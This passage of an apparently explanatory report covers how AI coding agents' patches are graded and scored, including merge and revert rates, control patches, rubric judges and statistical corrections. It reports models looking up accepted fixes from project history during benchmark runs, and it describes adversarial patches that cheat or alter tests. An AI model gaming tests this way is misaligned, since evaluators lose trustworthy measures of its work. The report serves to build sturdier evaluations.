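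The project Airbyte is an extreme case. A third party approved only 17 of its 162 human pull requests, compared with 72 of its 169 agent pull requests. Yet 152 of the human pull requests were merged, most of them by the people who wrote them. Human pull requests therefore had a far higher merge rate than agent ones despite a far lower rate of outside approval.

Agents now review many pull requests too. In projects where both people and agents write pull requests, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 57.6% of the reviewed agent pull requests had reviews only from agents, 8.1% only from people, and 34.3% from both. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer in 79.1% of 364 merged agent pull requests. Maintainers may have read those patches carefully without commenting, but a merge is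 still weaker evidence than an acceptance in METR's study, where a maintainer examined every patch.

A rejection can also be misleading. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites another, by Ehsani and colleagues, in which common reasons for rejection included reviewers abandoning the pull request and the pull request duplicating other work.

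### What happens after the merge

If a merged patch causes trouble, the project may revert it, which means undoing the change. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found a revert rate of 11.5% for people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues instead looked for a later pull request, within 30 days, that repaired the merged change. Both used pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025:

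| Agent | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Repaired within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 12.5% | 3.5% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest repair rate. These are compatible if its users tend to repair faulty changes instead of reverting them. Codex itself opened 59% of the repairs to its merged work, and the revert rate doesn't count these repairs. The Claude Code figures come from only 267 and 63 merged pull requests, so its rank in either column is uncertain.

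Another weakness in comparing agents' reverts with people's is that Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects where agents also worked, while around 70% of the agents' pull requests came from other projects. To find reverts, Kraishan searched for revert messages on later changes to the file that each pull request had altered most. This method misses code that someone rewrote without a revert message, and it could also count the reversal of a different change to the same file.

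Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged pull requests from agents and people in the same projects over the same period. They found that 3.68% of the agent pull requests needed a repair, against 2.34% of the human ones. The odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. A language model decided whether each later change repaired the earlier one, and people agreed with 90% of a sample of the repairs it identified. The comparison would miss faults in either group that nobody noticed within 30 days.

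A third measure is more favorable to agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people in Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant. The studies cover different projects and define a fault differently, so it remains unclear whether merged agent code is worse than merged human code.

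### More code and more releases

Companies can track acceptance internally. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests using AI. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

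The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise. This is reassuring, but reverts come after the changes they undo, so rapid growth in new pull requests can hold the share down for a while. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8 in the same comparison. The researchers describe the merge rate as nearly flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

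Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. A merge in April 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of human approval than a merge a year earlier. He and colleagues warn that merge and revert rates miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out harm to quality.

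Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to the point where a project publishes a new version. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the estimated increases were:

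| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The researchers attribute the decline to the steps people still perform, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. The extra commits may still have reached users, since a release can contain any number of them. If all the commits reached users, each release would hold about 2.2 times as many as before (2.8/1.3).

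Release counts don't measure the quality of the added code. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in the total use of apps during their first three months. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which.

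## Grading with better tests, rubrics and reviewers

Maintainers can judge whether a patch is worth merging, but few have time to review thousands of patches whenever a company releases a model. For repeatable grading, benchmark designers can write new tests for each task, divide the task into weighted criteria and give partial credit for those a patch meets, or write a rubric, a checklist that a language model uses to score the patch. Human review is still practical for small numbers of patches and for checking the other graders.

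### Tests of visible behavior

SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull request that fixed the bug, so they may depend on a name that only that fix uses. The startup Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026 with new tasks and new tests. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks, all written from scratch, in 91 open-source projects. The solutions were never added to those projects, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

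The tests in Datacurve's *DeepSWE* are written by hand and check the software's visible behavior. According to its documentation, the grader accepts any solution that behaves correctly, whatever its internal names or structure, and never uses the reference patch. For `pylint-4551`, such a test would run the diagram program on a class with type hints and check that the hints appear in the diagram. It would not import `get_annotation`, so a patch without a function of that name could pass. This approach works only if the task or the existing code determines how the tests access the new feature, for example through a particular command.

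The agent's copy of each project contains only the starting version. SWE-Bench Pro's containers held the full project history. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up the accepted fix in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed.

DeepSWE's reference solutions add an average of 668 lines across seven files, and its prompts are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. Someone has to write tests for each of these large changes, so the method can't produce thousands of tasks as easily as SWE-bench's can. In Datacurve's own audit, DeepSWE's tests gave far fewer wrong verdicts than SWE-Bench Pro's, though a language model decided which patches were correct. Behavior tests also can't detect duplicated or unreadable code.

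### Weighted criteria and partial credit

DeepSWE grades each run only as a pass or a fail, and the leading models are now hard to tell apart. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3%. The paper's own benchmark, released in November 2026, gives partial credit.

ExpertCrowd-SWE has 100 tasks, written by engineers for codebases they know well. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Each grader has a list of criteria, typically ten, with weights that add up to 1. Almost all the criteria are automatic checks of behavior, and a language model judges less than 1% of the total weight.

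Two further rules reflect what a maintainer would refuse to merge. A blocker is an essential criterion, and failing it caps the score below full credit. A gate is a condition with no weight, and failing it reduces the score to zero. If wᵢ is the weight of a criterion, cᵢ its score from 0 to 1, and κ the cap:

- score = 0 if any gate fails
- score = the smaller of Σwᵢcᵢ and κ if a blocker fails
- score = Σwᵢcᵢ otherwise

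A grader for the week-number task could use these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| A week number leads to the right dates | 0.4 |
| The tool accepts valid weeks and refuses impossible ones, such as week 60 | 0.3 |
| Exported reports show the right dates (blocker, with a cap of 0.6) | 0.3 |

The gate requires that the project's own tests still pass and that the agent has not altered them. An agent that gets everything right except the exported reports earns 0.7, which the blocker reduces to 0.6. If it had also altered one of the project's tests, it would get zero.

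Instructions about tests need careful wording. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in over 80% of their DeepSWE runs, but in only 28% and 18%, respectively, of their SWE-Bench Pro runs. The SWE-Bench Pro prompt tells agents not to modify tests, and the agents may have taken this as a reason not to write new ones, though the tasks also differ.

### Calibrating a grader with control patches

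A control patch is a patch whose correct verdict the designer already knows. Every ExpertCrowd-SWE grader must give the reference solution exactly 1.0, with every criterion passing. It must give 0, with every criterion failing, to both the untouched code and a patch that only adds a comment.

The zero rule prevents the problem described earlier, where an empty patch passes 98% of the tests. It also affects how the author writes criteria. The old reporting tool refuses all week numbers, so the untouched code would pass a criterion that only required it to refuse week 60. The criterion above therefore also requires the tool to accept valid weeks. Checks that existing features still work can go into a gate, where they earn no credit.

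Nearly half of the tasks have further controls. In 35 tasks the grader must pass an alternative valid solution, in 30 it must fail an adversarial patch that tries to cheat, and in 42 it must give a low score to a lazy one. For the week-number task, the author might use these five controls:

| Control patch | Correct score | What a wrong score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | 1.0 | A test is broken or contradicts the solution |
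| The untouched code | 0 | A criterion gives credit for old behavior |
| Alternative: converts each week number to an ordinary date on entry, so the rest of the program needs no change | 1.0 | A test depends on the reference solution's structure |
| Lazy: accepts any week number but always returns January 1 | 0 | The tests check for errors but not for the right date |
| Adversarial: returns stored answers for the examples in the request | 0 | The tests use only those examples |

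Suppose the alternative patch scores only 0.6 because one test calls the date parser directly. The author can rewrite that test to enter the date through the tool's normal command. The author should then rerun all five controls, because the lazy patch might also pass a looser test.

Controls reveal only the faults their author thought to look for. Agents may write valid solutions that no control resembles, and more than half of the tasks have no controls beyond the basic ones. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check the graders on real agent runs, which would give a better estimate of how often the graders are wrong.

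### Reading a partial-credit score

Seven models attempted each ExpertCrowd-SWE task five times, and the four leading models had these results:

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
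| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |

Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3% is an average that includes partial credit; only about a quarter of its runs earned full credit. Partial credit is more useful for comparing weaker models. The bottom four earned full credit in 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, too few to separate them well, but their average scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini clearly ahead of the other three.

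The gap between the top two models could be due to chance, and it also depends on how the evaluator treats unfinished runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If they had counted those 27 runs as zeros alongside the 500 scored ones, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra. DeepSWE's leaderboard, by contrast, counts timeouts as failures.

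Blockers and gates lowered the score of about one run in ten and did not change the ranking. The researchers chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the scores don't reliably show how agents perform on ordinary work.

### How SWE Atlas uses rubrics

Refactoring means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. Tests of existing behavior are a weak way to grade this work because they also pass on the untouched code. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore combine tests with rubrics in SWE Atlas. Its refactoring tasks have an average of 18 tests and 17.4 rubric items. Each rubric item is a statement about the patch that a language model marks yes or no.

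Most of the items are must-haves. They check that the agent completed the restructuring, removed the old code and made no harmful changes. Items about documentation do not affect the score. A patch passes only if it passes the tests and satisfies every must-have item.

The k6 task described earlier shows what a rubric can add. The instructions said to remove an old method called `SetMain`, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it in place beside the new code. The patch failed a hidden test for a different reason, but without that fault it could have passed the tests and still left the project with two ways to do the same job.

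Graded by tests alone, each of eight models would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. Their pass rates on the must-have items were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Siegel lists common faults, including code that the agent failed to update and old code left in place but no longer used.

A rubric can be too narrow, just as a test can. Three experts reviewed the SWE Atlas items, and the researchers removed any that at least two experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Under the judge's instructions, a location introduced by "such as" is only an example, so an agent may move shared code elsewhere.

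### Do model judges agree with engineers?

The researchers compared model judges with people on 200 SWE Atlas verdicts. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, and became the official judge. When it graded the same 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the items. This shows that it is consistent, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake. Three newer models agreed less closely with one another (kappas of 0.74 to 0.84), so replacing the judge could change scores.

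Claude Opus 4.5 had also written some of the answers in the comparison with people, and the researchers don't report how often two people agreed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) explains why that figure matters, citing Elangovan and colleagues, who found that on disputed items a judge can agree with the majority more closely than the human raters agree with one another. They recommend reporting agreement separately for clear and disputed items.

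*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) includes a human comparison. The benchmark has 60 deliberately vague requests and 1,287 criteria. Its grader, GPT-6 Sol, reads the trajectory, runs the code and treats test results as evidence instead of as the score. In one task, a user asked for a way to split charity donations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one and its 267 tests passed, but the app already had that feature. A good engineer would have pointed this out, and a test of the requested behavior would not catch the mistake.

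On 293 verdicts, three candidate judge models agreed with an engineer 85% to 86% of the time, and a second engineer agreed with the first 85% of the time. The models therefore seem about as reliable as a person, although both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own whenever it was unanimous, which probably raised the agreement. The comparison also did not include GPT-6 Sol.

Small grading error rates matter more when a patch must satisfy every important criterion. *sudo L7* has about six such criteria per task. If the grader had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, a patch that met all six would fail 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

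### Leniency and shared errors

Judges do worse on patches that look right but contain a bug. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 Django patches to review, all of which had passed the original SWE-bench tests. The researchers counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, using their own checks and the stronger *SWE-ABS* tests by Yu and colleagues. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

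| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

Even the strictest setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The researchers estimate that about one in six incoming patches for Django is wrong. At that rate, this reviewer would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

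The judges may be less lenient than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behavior that the failing test checks, so the judges may have been right to accept some of them. But Claude Opus 5.5 assessed this and was also one of the three reviewers, so it could have made the same mistakes in both roles.

All the reviewers shared some errors. In a later check, the three models each reviewed three more patches at three effort settings, and all 27 reviews accepted the patch. Two of the three patches were wrong according to the corrected labels, so a vote among these reviewers would not have caught them.

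Remembering the official fix did not seem to help either. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews that appeared to rely on this memory, and 46% in other reviews. Shen and colleagues note that harder patches could explain this difference.

A judge's leniency can also depend on which agent it is grading. Li (*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, 2026) had three models judge patches from 35 coding agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, showing them only the issue and the patch. The judges accepted more of the patches that failed the tests when the agent was more capable, even on the same tasks. Suppose two versions of an agent each pass the tests on 60% of tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of the passing patches. If it also accepts 30% of the old version's failed patches and 40% of the new version's, their judged scores are 66% and 70%, a four-point improvement that the test results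 do not show.

In 8 of 60 comparisons between versions, a judge found a clear improvement that the tests could not establish. The judges may sometimes be right, because unfair tests cause a larger share of a stronger agent's failures, as explained earlier. Li has not yet had people review the patches independently.

Model judges can also be too strict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models often rejected correct solutions to short programming problems, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that verdicts depend on the model, the prompt and the type of task. A designer should therefore test the exact judge and prompt on correct and incorrect patches like those the judge will grade.

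### Choosing a grader for the task

| Grader | Cost | Repeatability | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior tests | Expert time for each task, then little per patch | High if the environment is stable | Code quality and requirements that nobody tested |
| Weighted criteria | The same, plus time to set the weights | High for automatic checks, but the score depends on the chosen weights | A good average can hide how few tasks are finished |
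| Rubric with a model judge | Expert time for each task, then a model fee per patch | High with the same judge, lower if the judge or prompt changes | Plausible bugs and mistakes that models share |
| Human review | Skilled time for every patch | Limited, because reviewers disagree | Bugs that are hard to see by reading, and personal taste |

Behavior tests are usually the best way to grade a small fix because the right result is often clear, and a few control patches can show whether the tests are too strict or too weak. A model judge is a poor substitute because it accepts many plausible but wrong fixes, though its objections can still help a person find patches worth checking.

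Weighted criteria suit an open-ended feature, since an agent may complete only some of its parts. Gates can protect existing behavior. If the request also leaves room for judgment, as in the donation task, the designer can add rubric items about whether the agent noticed an existing feature or a hidden risk. The designer should report the share of runs that earn full credit beside the average score.

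A refactoring needs tests to show that behavior has not changed and a rubric to check whether the structure has improved. The untouched code is an especially useful control because it should pass the tests of existing behavior and fail the rubric items about restructuring and cleanup.

Human review is most useful where reasonable engineers could disagree about the design. It is a weak standard for ranking models by small differences, because maintainers in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) accepted only 68% of the human-written reference patches. It takes less of engineers' time to have them write the control patches and check a sample of the automatic verdicts.

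When a benchmark combines several graders, separate scores are more informative than a single total. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, whose aims include following a project's conventions, reports both a "basic" and a "tasteful" solve rate. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on both, with 61.8% and 39.3%.

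## Correcting and reporting a score

Every grader makes some mistakes, and these affect the resolve rate. An evaluator who knows how often the tests reject correct patches and accept wrong ones can estimate the true share of correct patches.

### The correction formula

The calculation uses these rates:

- t, the true rate: the share of all patches that are correct
- r, the false-rejection rate: the share of correct patches that fail the tests
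- f, the false-pass rate: the share of wrong patches that pass the tests

Correct patches that pass make up t(1 − r) of all patches, and wrong patches that pass make up (1 − t)f. The observed resolve rate, p, is the sum of the two:

p = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)f

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (p − f) / (1 − r − f)

In the 100-patch example near the start, the tests failed 10 of 70 correct patches (r = 14.3%) and passed 6 of 30 wrong ones (f = 20%). The observed rate was 66%, and (0.66 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.143 − 0.20) gives the true rate of 70%.

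*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. The 2025 paper applies the formula to language models that act as judges, but the formula works for any pass-or-fail grader, including hidden tests.

The two errors cancel when t = f / (r + f). If r is 15% and f is 10%, that happens at a true rate of 40%. Measured scores are too high below that rate and too low above it. The errors also shrink the gaps between models by a factor of 1 − r − f, so a true difference of 20 points shows up as 15. As r + f approaches 100%, the correction divides by a number close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable.

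The error rates are themselves estimates, because someone has to review a sample of patches to find them. Suppose a model resolves 66% of 500 tasks. Reviewers examine 100 correct and 100 wrong patches and find that the tests failed 15 of the correct ones and passed 10 of the wrong ones. The corrected rate is 0.56 / 0.75, or 74.7%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its uncertainty, where n is the number of tasks and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong patches reviewed:

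variance = [p(1 − p)/n + t² r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀] / (1 − r − f)²

Without Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the corrected score has a 95% confidence interval of 74.7% ± 9.1 points, compared with 66% ± 4.2 points for the uncorrected score. Estimating the false-rejection rate adds more uncertainty here than using only 500 tasks does, and estimating the false-pass rate adds very little. The reviewers should therefore spend any extra time on correct patches. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect patches, then using the results to choose the mix for the rest.

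### Datacurve's error rates

In May 2026, Datacurve estimated these errors for SWE-Bench Pro and for its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports the results:

| Benchmark | Rejected although correct | Accepted although wrong |
|---|---|---|
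| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The 24% and 8.5% are probably shares of all runs, since they add up to 32.5% and VentureBeat reports that the tests gave wrong verdicts on 32% of the runs. VentureBeat describes the 24% as how often the tests rejected correct solutions, which would make it r in the formula. But if 24% and 8.5% were r and f, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%.

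If they are shares of all runs, the correction needs only addition and subtraction: true rate = observed rate + false rejections − false passes. The two readings give these results:

| Observed rate | If the figures are shares of all runs | If they are r and f |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.5% | 31.9% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| 80% | 95.5% | 105.9%, which is impossible |

At 60% the readings happen to agree, but at 30% they are almost 14 points apart. The middle column also assumes that the shares stay the same at every score. That can't be true in general, because a model that writes correct patches for only 10% of the tasks can't have 24% of its patches wrongly rejected.

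Another pair of Datacurve's percentages has a similar problem, because two sources describe them differently. VentureBeat reports that 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes on SWE-Bench Pro and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's came from looking up the accepted fix. In a conference talk, Datacurve gave the same numbers as how often the models tried to recover the fix, which would be a share of all runs rather than of passes. Under either description, the correction formula would not remove these passes, since a copied fix is usually correct.

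Datacurve has an interest in the outcome, because it built the rival benchmark and produces training data for coding models. It has published the tasks and trajectories, so others can repeat the audit. Its later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the tests and the judge, which is more accurate than calling it an error rate. The model judges described earlier accepted many plausible but wrong patches. A judge with that fault would count some patches that the tests correctly rejected as false rejections and miss some false passes, so the 24% may be too high and the 8.5% too low.

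The effective sample is also smaller than the number of runs. Ten configurations with three runs on each of 30 tasks make 900 runs, which would give the 24% a margin of error of about 3 points if the runs were independent. But if a task's tests tend to reject every correct patch, its 30 runs add little more information than one. In the extreme case where every run on a task got the same verdict, the margin would be about 15 points.

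DeepSWE's low error rates also need a caveat. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, June Kim (2026) ran each reference solution through its own tests. All 113 failed at first because the test machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed that, four (3.5%) still failed, even when run alone. Kim did not determine whether the tasks were broken, the tests were flaky or the environment had changed. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time, so Datacurve's audit may not have included any of them.

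Datacurve removed flaky tests from DeepSWE and changed its grading setup in June. According to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the top models stayed in the same order, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37% and GPT-5.5 at medium effort rose from 48% to 54%. Error rates measured on the old version therefore need to be measured again on the new one before anyone uses them to correct its scores.

### Why one correction does not fit every model

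If an evaluator uses the same r and f for every model, the correction applies the same linear function to every score. It can change the gaps between models but not their order, so it can't fix a ranking that is wrong because the tests are stricter for some models than for others.

In the earlier memory example, Agent B wrote more correct patches but scored lower, because Agent A remembered some of the names that unfair tests required. The tests rejected only 10% of A's correct patches, compared with 20% of B's. There were no false passes. The shared rate below is the share of both agents' correct patches that the tests rejected:

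| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 63% | 60% |
| Corrected with a shared r of 15.2% | 74.3% | 70.7% |
| Corrected with each agent's own r | 70% | 75% |

Only separate corrections put B ahead. An evaluator therefore needs reviewed patches from both agents.

No single correction can apply to every model's SWE-Bench Pro score. If the tests rejected 24% of every model's correct patches (r = 24%), an agent whose patches were all correct would score 76%. The best public score is 80.3%, so the tests must be rejecting fewer than 20% of that model's correct patches.

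Two leading models also switch order between benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, according to Anthropic system card figures listed by Tech Jack Solutions. On DeepSWE v1.1, GPT-5.5 leads 67% to 59%. Different false-rejection rates could cause this reversal, but so could copied fixes or real differences in skill, since DeepSWE's tasks are much larger. The scaffolds also differ. Reviewing both models' SWE-Bench Pro patches would help separate these explanations.

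Patches reviewed by a language model still need separate checks. In Li's study of 35 agents, GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of the patches that had failed the tests, depending on which agent wrote them. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the range was 7.5% to 95%. Some of those patches may have been correct, but a judge's average error rate can't substitute for its error rate on a particular agent.

Correcting an automatic scorer's results separately for each condition requires many reviewed examples. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two conditions in a study of interactive language models, with only 48 reviewed examples per condition. The difference between the conditions fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The paper recommends such a correction only when a paired rating of the cases being compared is unavailable or too expensive.

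### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, yet the best score is 80.3%. If no agent could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. At least about 10 points of the best score therefore come from tasks that reviewers judged broken.

The exact minimum depends on which of OpenAI's two reviews is right. A score of 80.3% means 587 of the 731 public tasks. Even if the model solved every sound task, the remaining passes must have come from broken ones:

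| Review | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Minimum passes on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted | 200 | 531 | 56 (7.7 points) |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 (14.4 points) |

The real numbers are probably higher. If the model solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed 109 of the 200 broken tasks by the first count, or 153 of the 249 by the second.

A broken task can be easy to pass if its tests check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes such a task from the forum software NodeBB, where the agent must let people with an invitation register without an email address. The tests still supply an email address during registration, so a patch that leaves out the main change can pass. Tests that check too little were the most common fault in the post's audit of 100 random tasks.

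Weak tests can't explain all these passes. OpenAI's reviews found that low coverage was the main fault in only about 30 or 69 tasks, depending on the review. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 26 or 36 passes came from tasks with overly strict tests or faulty instructions. On those tasks, the model may have made the same choice as the original developer, remembered that choice or looked it up.

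An agent may have to write wrong code to pass a task's tests. One task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, includes a function that should check whether a value is missing from a list. The original developers made it do the opposite by mistake, and the benchmark kept the tests from before they corrected it. The test expects "false" for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, even though 3 is missing from the list, so a correct function fails.

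Subtracting all these points from the score would be wrong, because a patch that passes an overly strict test may still be correct. The overall score is also a poor guide to performance on the sound tasks. By the agent-assisted count, the model could have passed from 387 to all 531 of them, or 73% to 100%. Calculating the actual figure requires a label for each task, and Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that OpenAI did not publish its labels.

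### How much the choice of tasks matters

A score would also change if the benchmark contained a different set of equally suitable tasks. For a score p from one run on each of n independent tasks, the 95% margin is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin of sampling error is ±3.5 points for a score of 80% on 500 tasks and ±8.5 points for a score of 70% on 113 tasks. Neither margin accounts for grading errors. Adding tasks with the same grading faults would narrow the margin without bringing the score closer to the true rate.

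Leaderboards don't all use the same kind of interval. DeepSWE runs each configuration four times on all 113 of its tasks, and its interval reflects how much the score varies from run to run, as Epoch AI notes. It lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 59% ± 2. The 2-point margin shows how closely a repeat on the same tasks should match, but it doesn't account for the choice of tasks. Including that would widen the margin to between 4.5 points, if the four runs on each task were independent, and 9.1 points, if they always had the same outcome.

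Counting the four runs as 452 separate tasks would produce the 4.5-point margin even if the runs were not independent. To avoid this mistake, an evaluator can average the runs for each task and calculate the margin from those averages. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for evaluations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones when the calculation allows for repeated samples.

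Tasks from the same project may also resemble one another, and Django supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculated scores with equal weight for each project. One agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, with an interval from 69.0% to 83.3%, about twice as wide as the simple formula gives. The study also compared every pair among the top ten submissions, treating two points as the smallest difference that matters in practice. Only 5 of the 45 pairs had a stable order. For 39 pairs there was too little evidence to decide, and for the remaining one the order depended on how the projects were weighted.

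### Comparing two results on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task. A paired test uses only the tasks that one agent resolves and the other doesn't, because tasks that both resolve or both fail don't show which agent is better.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues in which GPT-5 received messages about relevant files shows how this works:

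1. GPT-5 resolved 39 tasks with the messages that it had failed without them, and failed 24 that it had resolved before. The other 437 outcomes did not change.
2. If the messages made no difference, each of the 63 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss.
3. In 63 coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 39 to 24 happens about 8% of the time. This is the p-value of 0.08.

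The net gain is 15 tasks, or 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 6.1. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of 500 tasks would give a much wider interval, from about −2.8 to 8.8. Pairing therefore removes a lot of irrelevant variation, but the paired interval still includes zero, so the result doesn't establish an improvement.

If one loss had been a gain instead (40 gains to 23 losses), the p-value would have fallen to about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Such a small change should not turn "no effect" into "an effect", so the interval is more useful than a verdict on significance. Kim and colleagues estimate that 500 tasks give only a 50% chance of detecting a true 3-point improvement, and an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point one. A result that isn't significant is weak evidence against a small improvement.

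Partial-credit scores need a slightly different test. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculate the difference between two models on each task, then randomly reverse the signs of those differences 20,000 times. The p-value is the share of these trials in which the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. They also adjust for multiple comparisons. Without adjustment, six independent comparisons between equally good models would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time at the usual threshold.

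Paired tests often show that leaderboards rank entries more finely than the results support. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested 29 pairs of neighboring entries near the top of SWE-bench Verified and could not establish an order for any of them. Grouping such entries into one tier would be more honest than numbering them. Even a clear paired result can be unfair, because the test assumes that every pass and failure was scored correctly.

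### What a report should contain

Ganhotra argues for the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The trail should accompany the score and include what reviewers found, which hidden requirements the tests impose, how the evaluator handled leaked solutions, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the report should also give a score for those tasks alone.

Some of this information already appears in footnotes. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI noted on its launch page for GPT-5.5 that labs had seen evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic said in its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorization checks flagged some problems. These notes are useful warnings, but readers need results for individual tasks to work out how much each problem changes a score.

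A report should also state the rules on attempts, since retries and feedback can raise a score considerably. DeepSWE's leaderboard excludes infrastructure errors from its scores. Its v1.1 results are also published with a note that 73 of Claude Fable 5's 2,260 runs did not finish because a US government directive suspended access to the model, and that the scores cover only completed runs.

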